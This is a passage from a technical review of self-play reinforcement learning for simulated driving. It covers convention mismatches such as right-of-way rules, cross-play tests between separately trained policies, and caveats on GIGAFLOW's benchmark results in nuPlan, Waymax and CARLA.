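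MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, measure this risk as "vulnerability", which is the policy's payoff with its training partners minus its lowest payoff with any partners it might meet. Vulnerability is zero at an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, but with three players it can be positive even if the game is purely competitive. In their example, players 1 and 2 can each attack the other or attack player 0, who can relax or defend. While 1 and 2 attack each other, player 0 loses nothing by relaxing. If player 0 still relaxes when two new opponents both attack it, it loses to both.

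MacQueen and Wright also prove that vulnerability stays limited in some multiplayer games. The game must nearly split into separate two-player contests, each with a fixed total payoff, and an equilibrium of the whole game must be close to an equilibrium in every contest. Their experiments with a small poker game suggest that self-play finds strategies that roughly meet these conditions, which may explain its success in multiplayer poker. Driving is far from meeting them, because both drivers lose when their cars crash.

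### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

The board game Diplomacy can be played with two players or seven under almost the same rules, which allows a comparison between the two settings. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, by self-play without any human data on the "no-press" version, in which players cannot talk to each other. In the two-player game, DORA beat top human players, with an average score of 78% after a correction for luck.

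With seven players, the results depended on who the other players were. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human games, scored 11.0%, where equal strength would give 14.3%. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%. Lack of skill cannot explain both results, and Bakhtin and colleagues think DORA had settled on an equilibrium very different from the human one. A single copy from one DORA run also scored only between 3% and 8% among six copies from another run with a different random seed.

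This may be because an attack in Diplomacy often needs a second player's support, and the order to support must match the order to attack exactly. Two allies may have several equally good ways to divide the work, and an agent that expects one way will fail with partners who use another.

The starting point of training greatly affected the results. When Bakhtin and colleagues started from networks trained on human games, the agent scored 36.3% among six SearchBots but only 3.2% among six DORAs. The agents in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) also start from networks that imitate human play, and Cornelisse and colleagues credit this line of work with producing agents that coordinate better with people.

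Diplomacy also shows a limit of the two-player guarantee, which covers only exact equilibria. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another program specifically to beat the two-player DORA, and it won 90.5% of the time. A network can play better than any human and still be some way from an equilibrium.

### A junction with two workable rules

Suppose two cars arrive at the same moment, at right angles, at a junction without signs. Under the rule "right first", the car coming from the right goes first, as in much of continental Europe. "Left first" would work just as well if everyone followed it. A driver can also wait to see what the other one does. This table gives invented payoffs for one of the drivers:

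| | Other follows "right first" | Other follows "left first" | Other waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Follow "right first"** | 1 | −10 | 1 |
| **Follow "left first"** | −10 | 1 | 1 |
| **Wait and see** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When the two cars follow different rules, either both go or both stop. In the table, a mismatch has an average penalty of 10 because some mismatches end in a crash.

Among copies, "right first" and "left first" both earn 1, so the training return favors neither, and chance early in training can decide between them. Suppose no copy waits, a share p follows "right first", and the rest follow "left first". "Right first" earns p − 10(1 − p), or 11p − 10, and "left first" earns 1 − 11p. "Right first" earns more when p exceeds one half, so a chance majority of 51% will tend to grow until everyone follows the rule. Another run with a different random seed may start at 49% and end with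 the opposite rule. Waiting is unlikely to last among copies, because two drivers who both wait block each other and earn nothing, and whichever one learns to move earns 1.

Now put the trained policy among humans, 95% of whom follow "right first" while the rest follow "left first":

- Follow "right first": 0.95 · 1 + 0.05 · (−10) = 0.45
- Follow "left first": 0.05 · 1 + 0.95 · (−10) = −9.45
- Wait and see: 0.5

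Two policies that scored the same in training now differ by almost ten points. Waiting narrowly beats even the policy that learned the human rule, because a mismatch lowers the score so much. Following the rule is better only if more than about 95.5% of humans follow it.

### What varied partners can teach

Suppose half of the training partners follow "right first" and half follow "left first". Following either rule then earns −4.5, and waiting earns 0.5, so the policy learns to wait. With these payoffs, waiting is the best choice whenever between about 4.5% and 95.5% of partners follow "right first". The human population in the example lies just inside that range, so the policy would choose the best available action among these humans, even though its training included no humans and did not indicate which rule they follow.

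This helps only if the range of training partners includes the way humans behave. If 99% of humans followed "right first", following the rule would give a reward of 0.89, and a policy that still waited would lose almost half of that. The policy does worse with people who behave unlike any training partner. In the example, every training partner followed one rule or the other, so the other car always moved after a short wait, and the policy had no reason to learn how to end a standoff. When it meets a human who also waits, neither car moves. GIGAFLOW's randomised drivers add useful variety, but they may still share a single rule for who goes first.

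Too much caution also has measurable drawbacks with real people's behaviour. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 96 people played a screen game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, and both want to cross first without colliding. Yang and colleagues then had five language models play one side against recorded human moves. Prompting the models to put avoiding collisions above passing first lowered the estimated collision risk, but made them less likely than humans to go first. Human pairs coordinated poorly when both players raced or both held back.

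### Separately trained partners in other games

Lerer and Peysakhovich studied incompatible conventions in a simple traffic game. Ten agents move around a grid of roads, each observing only its surroundings. An agent earns 1 for each goal it reaches and loses 5 for hitting another agent. In 20 separate training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Agents did well within their own group, but an agent earned less when it joined nine agents that drove on the other side.

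Their remedy was to add a small amount of imitation. During training, the agent maximises

return + λ · Σ log π(a | s)

where the sum runs over observed actions a in situations s from the group it will join, π is the probability that the agent's policy gives to that action, and λ sets the weight of imitation. Twenty observed actions, two from each driver, were enough to steer training towards the group's side of the road. Behaviour cloning on the same twenty actions did not produce a competent driver. The observations only had to select a convention, while self-play supplied the driving skill. Cornelisse and colleagues later applied a related idea to realistic traffic scenes with a human anchor, a model of human driving that pulls the policy towards it during training.

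Two other games in the same paper show that there may be more than two possible conventions, and that they may not be equally likely. In one, a speaker must name one of three landmarks with a vocabulary of 20 symbols. This allows 20 · 19 · 18 = 6,840 different languages, so two separately trained agents will almost never share one. The other is a stag hunt, in which two agents can each gather plants for 1 point or catch a stag together for 5 points each. Hunting is worthwhile only if the partner hunts too, and early in training the partner is not good at it. Agents trained with ordinary self-play did not learn to hunt together in any run, which shows that training can consistently miss a convention even when it would be better for everybody.

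However, all of these partners were trained agents, and Lerer and Peysakhovich assumed that the group already follows a stable convention, whereas human drivers are less uniform.

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players cannot see their own cards and rely on a few hints about colour or number. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve agents with the same self-play method but different seeds and network designs. Out of a perfect score of 25, the agents averaged 23.97 with their own copies and 2.52 in cross-play, where a policy plays with partners it did not train with. In one pair, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

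Hu and colleagues reduced this problem by relabelling the colours at random, separately for each player, in every training game. A code such as "blue means discard" then stops working, because the partner may see the same card as red. Their method maximises the pair's average return, J(π₁, φ(π₂)), over all relabellings φ that leave the rules unchanged. Relabelling raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Training the agents to predict which cards were playable raised it to 17.65 without relabelling and 22.07 with it. Training a population of different agents together, a more familiar way to vary partners, did not produce good cross-play.

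Relabelling removes only conventions that depend on the labels. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), agents trained this way tend to adopt a convention based on numbers instead, in which a hint about a card's number means the partner should play it. At the invented junction, relabelling would swap left and right, so the policy would have to treat both rules as equally likely and would mostly wait. It could not find out which rule the local drivers use, because the simulator doesn't contain that information.

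Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each of two agents. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a strong self-play agent, which had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Agents trained by the same method can evidently share habits that people don't have.

Carroll and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in a simplified form of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They trained some agents by self-play and others with a model cloned from a few recorded human games, then paired both kinds with 60 people online. The agents trained with the human model did better than the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and about as well in the other two. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually expected everyone to move in the same direction,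 clockwise or anticlockwise, for a given part of the task. When a person went the other way, the agent kept colliding with them until the person gave in.

The advantage was smaller with real people than with a simulated human, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. A driver who meets an unfamiliar car once at a junction has less chance to do this. Carroll and colleagues also consider whether the human model, which behaves more erratically than a self-play partner, may have helped simply by exposing the agent to more situations. They think this is unlikely because population-based training should then have helped too, and it did not. But they trained a separate agent for each kitchen, and they accept that an agent trained on many layouts might have to learn more general habits, perhaps the same ones as humans. GPUDrive and GIGAFLOW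 are closer to that case because they train one policy on many scenes.

### How many conventions driving allows

Hanabi and the language game may exaggerate the problem, since a colour or a symbol can mean anything, whereas a car's movements have physical consequences. A car already in the middle of a junction cannot sensibly let others go first, and one that is three seconds ahead of the others can usually cross without affecting them. If physics, road geometry and the need to avoid collisions rule out most other ways of driving, self-play among copies could find much of what humans do.

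*Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (Pal, Philion and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence for this view. Pal and colleagues rewarded simulated cars for reaching their destinations quickly and smoothly without crashing, but not for obeying traffic rules. The cars still learned to keep to lanes and use traffic lights, and the paper also lists right of way among the seven behaviours that emerged. One reason to expect a first-come order is that serving cars in order of arrival minimises the average wait if they all take about equally long to cross.

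These rules depended on the training conditions. Cars obeyed the lights more in denser traffic and when their simulated laser scanners were less reliable. In sparse traffic, they circled the junction as if it were a roundabout. Pal and colleagues expect cars with complete maps and exact knowledge of other cars to drive aggressively and unlike humans, because they can slip through gaps without relying on a rule. GIGAFLOW's exact observations may therefore remove some of the pressure that produced human-like rules in this study.

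Pal and colleagues also found that the need for a rule does not determine its content. They note that driving on the left is no better or worse than driving on the right. Their cars received each signal state as a number rather than a colour, and the researchers had to watch every trained policy to learn which number it treated as red. The policies had learned to use traffic lights, but a car that treated green as red would be dangerous on a real street.

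GIGAFLOW's reward already settles the direction of traffic and the meaning of a red light, so convention mostly has to settle the order in which cars go. Human behaviour here follows physics to some extent. Across 3,456 human encounters in the game used by Yang and colleagues, the player with the better starting position and speed tended to cross first. When starting conditions were equal, the car went first more often than the pedestrian, who stood to lose more in a collision. Vinitsky and colleagues likewise saw no sign of incompatible conventions in Nocturne, though they claim this only for agents as skilled as those they tested.

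A few ambiguous encounters can still greatly reduce a policy's average payoff. If timing settles 90% of meetings at the invented junction, with a payoff of 1, and the rule matters only in the remaining 10%, a "left first" policy among the same humans would earn 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−9.45) = −0.045, compared with 0.945 for "right first". The "left first" policy would do worse on average than not driving at all, even though 90% of its encounters would look normal.

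### What theory cannot settle

The answer for real driving depends on how often the order at a junction is open, how many humans follow the usual rule, and how large the penalty for a mismatch is, all of which the theory takes as given. If the mismatch penalty were 5 instead of 10, the "right first" policy would score 0.7 among the example's humans, and waiting would no longer be the best choice.

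Theory also does not identify which convention a particular training run will reach. In the stag hunt, the path of training can heavily favour one equilibrium, and neural networks may never reach an exact equilibrium. Drivers at a real junction also have several seconds to slow down, creep forward and revise their guesses, whereas in the table they choose only once. That time could turn many mismatches into short delays, if the policy has learned to respond when people slow down or creep forward.

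Pairing driving policies from separate training runs can reveal incompatible conventions without any human data. Success is harder to interpret, because policies that coordinate with each other may still fail with human drivers. In Hanabi, an agent cooperated with other agents trained the same way but failed with people.

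## Tests of policies among copies of themselves

The simplest way to test a self-play policy is to let it control every vehicle, as in training. The maps, starting positions and goals can be new, but all the drivers still have the same habits. A high score therefore shows that the policy is competent and consistent with its copies, but not that it is compatible with other drivers.

### How often the copies reach their goals

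Vinitsky and colleagues tested their Nocturne policies on 200 scenes not used in training. The cars reached 71.7% of their goals and had a 20.3% collision rate. Cornelisse and colleagues give a higher goal figure, 80%, in their history of the simulators. They do not explain the difference, but their figure may refer to training scenes, since policies trained on only a few Nocturne scenes did better on those scenes. Some of the collisions probably come from errors in the data, because 4.9% of vehicles collide even when Nocturne replays the recorded human paths.

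Nocturne's policies learned to drive to a destination but were still poor at waiting and merging, and they failed most often when cars had to deal with each other. As a rough measure of interaction, Vinitsky and colleagues counted how often each vehicle's recorded path crossed another's. About a quarter of the vehicles had at least one crossing. As the number of crossings rose, the policies reached far fewer goals and collided much more often.

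After 15 hours of training, Kazemkhani and colleagues' GPUDrive policies reached 95% of their goals on 1,000 scenes from their training data. This result is not directly comparable with Nocturne's, which was measured on new scenes. Kazemkhani and colleagues estimated the maximum at about 98%, because the Waymo data mislabel some road edges and place a few goals behind barriers that cars may not cross. They also found that training on more scenes at once reduced the time per scene, from two minutes with 32 scenes to about 12 seconds with 1,024. This suggests that the policy was learning skills that carry over between scenes.

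*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* describes a GPUDrive policy that came much closer to a perfect score. Its small network, with about 50,000 parameters, trained for a day on 10,000 Waymo scenes. Each driver received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. The policy did almost as well on 10,000 new scenes, so it had not simply memorised the training scenes.

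| Policy | Test scenes | Goals reached | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nocturne | 200 new scenes | 71.7% | 20.3%, including road edges | Counted as collisions |
| GPUDrive (2024) | 1,000 training scenes | 95% | – | – |
| GPUDrive (2025) | 10,000 training scenes | 99.84% | 0.38% | 0.26% |
| GPUDrive (2025) | 10,000 new scenes | 99.81% | 0.44% | 0.31% |
| GPUDrive (2025) | 13 scenes with goals behind the cars | 53.5% | 10.0% | 6.7% |

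The 2025 averages include many cars that start beside their goals and only have to stay there. Without those cars, the policy reached 99.40% of its goals, while 0.5% of cars collided and 0.6% left the road. Each test lasts nine seconds, so one collision among 200 cars is one per 30 minutes of driving, which matches the paper's own estimate.

Small failure rates per car also add up within a scene. In 896 of the 10,000 new scenes, at least one car collided, left the road or missed its goal. This affects the paper's claim that self-play reduces collisions and off-road driving at least 15-fold compared with the best imitation-based traffic models. The paper reports that those models produce collisions in 5–6% of scenarios and off-road driving in 6–12%, but it reports self-play failures as shares of cars. If the figures for the imitation models do count scenarios, the improvement is much smaller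 than 15-fold. The self-play cars also receive the human driver's end point as their goal, which helps them considerably.

The remaining collisions happened mostly at junctions, on fast highways and in crowded scenes where one car had to let another pass. Roundabouts, which are rare in the data, made up 15% of the scenes with the highest collision rates. Cars with distant goals also took risks to arrive within the nine-second limit, such as squeezing past other cars in narrow lanes. A longer limit might prevent some of these collisions even if the policies were no more skilled.

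The policy did much worse when the task changed. Fewer than 2% of the cars in the training data make a U-turn or drive in reverse, and most of those that reverse are leaving a parking space. The researchers took 13 test scenes in which all 27 cars had reached their goals, and moved each goal to a point behind its car. The success rate fell to 53.5%. Another 15 minutes of training on the same 13 scenes raised it to 100%, but that doesn't show whether the cars could turn round in other scenes. Since all the drivers were copies of the same policy, the drop shows how much the policy depends on familiar tasks, but not how much it depends on familiar partners.

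With PufferDrive 2.0, Cornelisse and colleagues reproduced the results on 10,000 Waymo scenes in about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 24 hours in GPUDrive. Training a policy to reach a goal within nine seconds among copies of itself now takes little compute and is a nearly solved problem.

### Learning to merge

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used two harder scenes to track how GIGAFLOW's policy developed. One was a highway bottleneck, which they ran 100 times at each stage of training. After a hundred million steps, the cars crashed. At about five billion, they began to merge across several lanes, though cars from the far left lane still usually failed. After a hundred billion, the cars merged reliably.

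In the other scene, road closures force three streams of traffic into one, with no traffic lights. Some cars need only turn right, while others must turn left across traffic or make a U-turn. Early policies managed only the right turn. Later policies also managed left turns and U-turns, but all cars succeeded reliably only after a trillion steps.

Merging may have taken so long to learn because the cars rarely met the flowing traffic in which it matters early in training. The distances reported by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues imply average speeds of about 4 km/h over the first ten billion steps (3 million km), 11 km/h over the first hundred billion and 19 km/h over the full trillion. The cars presumably spent much of their early experience creeping, standing still or stuck after a crash.

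Merging requires both car control and agreement on who goes next, and the copies learned both. In the training traffic, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues saw zipper merges, where cars from two lanes take turns. Human drivers are often told to merge this way, so this is a good sign for compatibility with people. But the bottleneck score measures only whether each car gets past the obstruction, so the copies would score equally well with any merging order they all shared.

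### GIGAFLOW's 17.5 years between incidents

In GIGAFLOW's longest test, cars averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents in which they collided or left the road. These averages combine driving from many ten-minute episodes, and 17.5 years is equivalent to about 920,000 of them.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues made the traffic considerably easier than in training:

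| | Training | Long test |
|---|---|---|
| **Decisions per second** | About 3 | 15 |
| **Vehicles per world** | 1 to 150 | 50 |
| **Other vehicles observed** | Nearest 20 | Up to the nearest 40 |
| **Vehicle length** | 0.8 to 7 m | 2 to 5.5 m |
| **Noise in vehicle dynamics** | Yes | None |
| **Traffic lights** | Random timing, some missing | CARLA's standard system |
| **Driving style** | Random for each driver | Cautious for all drivers |
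| **Perceived vehicle size** | True size | 10 cm larger on each side |
| **Starting positions** | Random, without overlap | Random, with a minimum clearance |

Faster decisions let a car correct errors much sooner in the long test. At 10 m/s, it travels only about 70 centimetres between decisions, compared with 3 metres in training. The larger perceived size adds a safety margin to every pass. The standard traffic lights and shared cautious style also remove many of the surprises the cars faced in training.

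Cusumano-Towner and colleagues present the result to show that independent simulated drivers can keep realistic city traffic running for a long time, and these settings suit that purpose. A simulator whose cars keep crashing for no good reason is of little use for testing anything else.

For reference, the GIGAFLOW paper notes that human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. GIGAFLOW's figure is about 3.6 times as high, but the two figures measure different things. The human figure comes from real traffic, where people drive tired or drunk, roads are icy, tyres burst and children run into the street. It includes crashes that careful drivers could not avoid because someone else made a mistake. In the long test, a GIGAFLOW car has exact information about the vehicles around it and shares the road only with careful copies of itself. There are no pedestrians,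 since every simulated vehicle is at least two metres long and 1.5 metres wide.

The types of road also differ. The distance and time between incidents imply an average speed of about 20 km/h in the simulator, whereas the national figure for human drivers includes motorways, where people drive long distances without meeting a junction.

The comparison favours the humans in one respect, because GIGAFLOW's figure includes every collision and every departure from the road, while people often don't report minor bumps to the police. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also cite a figure for San Francisco of one crash per 24,800 km, which would make GIGAFLOW about 120 times better. The two human figures differ by a factor of 33, so the size of GIGAFLOW's apparent advantage depends heavily on which human drivers and crashes are counted.

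A fair comparison would put the GIGAFLOW policy and human drivers in the same traffic and count the same events. The long test instead measures how rarely copies of the policy interfere with each other. They could do well on it even if they decided who goes first differently from humans, as the copies that Sisask and colleagues tested often did. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) also trained a policy by self-play alone, on maps of Singapore. Driving among copies of itself, the policy reached nearly all its goals, but its movements resembled recorded human driving less than those of a policy that had started from human data.

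### Pairing policies from separate training runs

Cross-play tests a policy with partners from other training runs while keeping the simulator, reward and training method the same, so it should show when runs have settled on different conventions.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested whether policies in Nocturne drive worse with other policies than with copies of themselves. They used their best type of policy, trained five times on all the available scenes with different random seeds. For each pair of seeds, one policy drove half the cars and the other drove the rest, on the same 100 scenes. They compared the goal and collision rates with those of each policy among its own copies. Mixing the policies made no clear difference, and they concluded that there did not appear to be a coordination problem at this level of skill.

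This is direct evidence against incompatible conventions, but the test could easily have missed them. Nocturne scenes have about 8.5 controllable cars on average, so 100 scenes contain about 850. If a quarter of them cross another car's path, and half of those meet a car from the other run, only about 100 cars per pairing could face a clash of conventions. If such a clash made one in ten of them crash, the overall collision rate would rise by little more than one percentage point, which is no larger than the chance variation expected with 850 cars. Averaging over all ten pairings would reveal smaller effects, but some pairs of runs may share a convention by chance.

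The policies may also have been too unskilled to have firm conventions. They often failed in the encounters where a convention would matter, and Vinitsky and colleagues warn that incompatible habits could appear once policies handle those encounters better. GIGAFLOW's merging tests make this explanation plausible. Nocturne's policies trained for about three billion steps, and after a similar number, GIGAFLOW's cars were only beginning to merge across several lanes. Steps in the two simulators are not equivalent, but in both, the policies were still learning to deal with each other.

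Nocturne's goals could also have hidden a difference between policies from separate runs, because they include the human driver's final position and speed. A car whose human driver waited at the junction tends to have a nearby goal and a low target speed, while the car that went first has a distant goal. The policies could agree on which car goes first because the goals already indicate the order in the recording. Nocturne's cross-play result may not apply to GIGAFLOW, where goals come from random points on the map and don't indicate an order.

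In a newer cross-play test, Wang and colleagues paired policies from five training runs in every combination, and the mixed traffic did about as well as traffic made up of copies of one policy. Their policies are more capable than Nocturne's. In Singapore they failed to reach 7.7% of their goals, mostly because they ran out of time, and only 0.7% of cars had a collision. But these policies began as imitations of human drivers in Boston, and training kept pulling them back towards that starting point. This gave them a common source for their conventions, so their agreement is weak evidence of what pure self-play would produce.

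Different random seeds may also provide too little variety, since all the policies come from the same code. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines this outside driving, with 176 policies from 22 implementations of training methods meant to help agents coordinate with strangers. Half of the implementations produced policies too weak to use. Among the rest, policies coordinated as well across implementations as across seeds of the same implementation. Pairing seeds therefore seems a reasonable substitute for pairing agents from different programmers, at least with those methods. But people differ from these agents far more than one implementation differs from another, as the Hanabi games with human players showed.

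Cross-play between skilled driving policies also takes much less computing time than it used to. At PufferDrive's speed, training 20 separate policies on 10,000 Waymo scenes would take about five hours on one graphics processor and allow 190 pairings. To find clashes that Nocturne's test could have missed, researchers would need to choose scenes in which two cars arrive at nearly the same time, and give the cars goals that do not reveal which one went first.

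## Tests on standard benchmarks with scripted and recorded traffic

Standard benchmarks test a self-play policy among road users other than its own copies, so researchers can compare it with driving programs from other groups. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran a single GIGAFLOW policy on nuPlan, Waymax and CARLA without further training, and it beat the best earlier results they list on all three. In their abstract, they write that it did so in recorded real-world scenarios, "amidst human drivers", without having trained on human data.

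The recordings supplied the roads and every road user's starting position and speed in each scene. After that, a formula, not human drivers, controlled the speed of the other cars in both nuPlan and Waymax, as Cusumano-Towner and colleagues explain later in the paper.

| | nuPlan | Waymax | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scenes** | 1,118, from recordings in four cities | 44,097 Waymo recordings | Hand-designed events on routes of 1 to 3 km |
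| **Length** | About 15 seconds | 8 seconds | Several minutes |
| **Path of the other cars** | Centre line of a lane | The path the human drove | Lanes, with lane changes by fixed rules |
| **Speed of the other cars** | Intelligent Driver Model | Intelligent Driver Model | Fixed rules |
| **What counts** | At-fault collisions, staying on the road, direction, progress, time to collision, speed limit, comfort | Collisions, leaving the road, progress, feasible motion, distance from the human's path | Share of the route completed, reduced for infractions |

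In Waymax, the traffic around the policy therefore followed human paths but did not react as humans would. In nuPlan, the other cars followed artificial paths, and only the pedestrians and cyclists moved as recorded. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan benchmark, explains that its designers did not make pedestrians and cyclists reactive because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model.

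### The Intelligent Driver Model

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It describes cars following each other in a single lane. A car's acceleration depends on its speed v, the gap s to the car in front, and the rate Δv at which it is closing in on that car:

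dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + v · T + v · Δv / (2√(ab))

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v₀ the driver's desired speed, and b a comfortable rate of braking. On an empty road the last term in the brackets vanishes, so the car accelerates until it reaches v₀. That term makes the car brake when the gap to the car ahead becomes small compared with s\*, the gap the driver wants. This desired gap consists of a minimum distance s₀, the distance the car covers in time T, and an extra margin if the car ahead is slower.

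Suppose an IDM car drives at 10 m/s and would like to reach 15 m/s, with a = 1.5 m/s², b = 2 m/s², s₀ = 2 m and T = 1.5 s. These are invented but plausible values, and they give the following results:

- With no car ahead, it accelerates at 1.2 m/s².
- If a car 30 metres ahead drives at the same speed, the desired gap is 17 metres, and the IDM car accelerates at 0.7 m/s².
- If the car 30 metres ahead is standing still, the desired gap grows to 46 metres, and the IDM car brakes at 2.3 m/s².
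- If the standing car is only 10 metres ahead, the formula gives a braking rate of about 30 m/s², or three times gravity.

Treiber and colleagues designed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) to avoid collisions, partly by braking harder than necessary in an emergency. This braking can be harder than any ordinary car can manage. Unless a simulator limits it, an IDM car can avoid a collision after a cut-in that would cause a crash on a real road.

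The formula contains nothing about right of way. At the junction without traffic lights, a car waiting on the side road is not in front of the IDM car, so the IDM car keeps accelerating and never gives way. Once the side-road car pulls out into the IDM car's lane, it becomes the car in front, so the IDM car brakes and almost always gives way.

This explains two criticisms that seem to contradict each other. *nuPlan-R* (2025), which replaces nuPlan's scripted traffic with a learned model, describes an IDM car at a junction that always forces its way through. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, call IDM traffic "overly accommodating and reactive". A policy encounters the first behavior if it waits and the second if it goes.

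Such traffic is a poor test of conventions. In the earlier payoff table for the junction with two workable rules, "right first" and "left first" both earn 1 against a partner who waits. An IDM car behaves much like this partner when another car pulls out in time, so a policy with the wrong rule can score as well as one with the right rule. A policy that waits also does well, because the IDM car drives on and clears the junction. A policy does badly mainly if it pulls out too late for the other car to brake, which is a timing error under any convention.

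Tests with IDM traffic are still a useful check of competence. The GIGAFLOW policy never trained with IDM cars, which accelerate and brake by a different rule from copies of itself. If it could drive only among copies, it would probably have failed these tests.

### Results on nuPlan

nuPlan has two kinds of test in which the tested program actually drives. According to *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), all other road users repeat their recorded motion in the non-reactive version, while IDM controls the other vehicles in the reactive version. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used only the reactive version, which they consider the most realistic. The official test server was no longer available, so they used Val14, a public set of 1,118 scenes on which other groups had also reported scores.

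The GIGAFLOW policy scored 93.8 out of 100, compared with 92.2 for Diffusion-ES, the best earlier method, and 92.1 for the PDM-Hybrid planner. Repeated runs of the GIGAFLOW policy differed by about 0.1, so its lead is unlikely to be luck, but it comes from a small number of scenes. GIGAFLOW avoided at-fault collisions in 98.4% of the 1,118 scenes, about eight more scenes than Diffusion-ES (97.7%) and three more than PDM-Hybrid (98.1%). It also made more progress along its route and drove more comfortably than either. It was slightly worse than Diffusion-ES at keeping to the correct direction of travel, at 99.6% compared with 100%.

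The nuPlan score doesn't account for red-light violations. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that running a red light can even raise the score, because progress earns points and hard braking loses them. A high score therefore doesn't show that a policy obeys traffic lights. The listed score components also don't include yielding.

Some competing planners also had an advantage in IDM traffic. PDM-Closed, a close relative of PDM-Hybrid, extends IDM by proposing several paths, simulating them and picking the best. *CaRL* (2025) reports that it scored over 92 in both versions of the test. Planners trained on human recordings did worse in reactive traffic. Diffusion Planner, for example, scored 90 with replayed traffic but 83 with IDM traffic. *CaRL* attributes such drops to training only on non-reactive traffic. These planners may also expect other cars to behave like human drivers, which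 IDM cars do not. GIGAFLOW's policy would not have this disadvantage.

*CaRL* also tests a car that follows the recorded path of the human driver. This car scored 93.5 among replayed traffic but only 80.3 among IDM cars, because the other cars no longer did what the human had responded to. A real person would have reacted to the IDM cars, so this result doesn't show that GIGAFLOW's policy, which scored 93.8, drives better than people.

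*nuPlan-R* shows how much the choice of traffic model matters. In one set of scenes, the replayed human drive scored 75.9 among IDM cars and 94.3 among cars controlled by a generative model trained on human driving. In a second set, where scores were generally lower, replacing IDM with the learned model lowered PDM-Closed's score from 75.2 to 67.3 and raised the human drive's from 68.8 to 85.9. The ranking of PDM-Closed and the human drive reversed in both sets. The learned model only approximates human drivers, but the human drive fits it much better than it fits IDM, and the model's cars sometimes yield at junctions or cut in from the next lane. Running the GIGAFLOW policy in this traffic would test its compatibility with people better than running it among IDM cars.

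nuPlan requires a planned path rather than a single action, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues simulated the next 0.3 seconds in GIGAFLOW, with copies of the policy controlling every agent, and submitted the tested car's path. Copies of the policy don't drive the other cars in nuPlan, but 0.3 seconds is too short for this difference to affect who goes first.

### Results on Waymax

Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023), in *Waymax*, present a simulator that starts from the same Waymo recordings as Nocturne and GPUDrive. Its IDM cars follow their recorded paths and use the formula only to adjust their speed. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran their policy on the full validation set and took the results of the other methods from Fu and colleagues:

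| | Left the road | Collided | Average distance from the human's position | Progress relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIGAFLOW | 0.43% | 0.43% | 5.9 m | 146% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.11% | 4.59% | 2.3 m | 130% |
| DQN (reinforcement learning) | 3.74% | 6.50% | 9.8 m | 178% |
| Wayformer (imitation learning) | 7.89% | 10.68% | 2.4 m | 124% |
| Replayed human drive | 0.32% | 0.61% | 0 m | 100% |

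GIGAFLOW's collision rate was less than a tenth that of behaviour cloning, the best of the trained rivals. The set-ups differed slightly, but not enough to explain a gap this large. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues fixed the simulator's IDM cars, and the older results probably come from the version without the fix. They also had to calculate progress their own way, because Waymo had not released the route information.

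The policy also collided less often than the replayed human. But the replayed human could not respond when IDM cars departed from the recording, and measurement errors may make some recorded outlines overlap. As in nuPlan, the comparison is not between the policy and a person driving in the same traffic.

The progress figures average the ratio for each scene, so scenes in which the human hardly moved can inflate them. Over all scenes combined, the policy drove 6.8% farther than the humans had in the same time. It was also 5.9 metres from the human's position on average, more than twice the distance for behaviour cloning, as might be expected of a policy that was never trained to imitate anyone. As a result, cars following recorded paths often encountered the policy's car in places where the human's car had not been.

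As in Nocturne, the human's final position served as a goal, but the policy also received two more goals, 50 and 100 metres farther on, so it had no reason to stop where the human had stopped. This made it harder to guess from the goals which car had waited.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised a Waymax score that combines progress and failures. Their policy scores 99.16%, compared with at most 99.07% for the replayed human. The printed formula subtracts only scenes in which a car both collided and left the road, which would give a score of nearly 100%. The reported figure fits subtracting scenes with either failure, so the formula probably contains a misprint.

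Fu and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can overfit to simulated agents. A policy that trains among IDM cars may learn to rely on them braking. The GIGAFLOW policy could not have learned this, because it encountered IDM cars only in the test. It may have overfitted to copies of itself, but any such habits did not cause many collisions among IDM cars. Other researchers have since tested self-play policies with less accommodating traffic.

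### Results on CARLA

CARLA's drives last several minutes, long enough for mistakes to build up. The other cars follow fixed rules, react to the tested car and can change lanes. Along the route, the simulator also triggers events based on common types of accident, such as a pedestrian running into the road.

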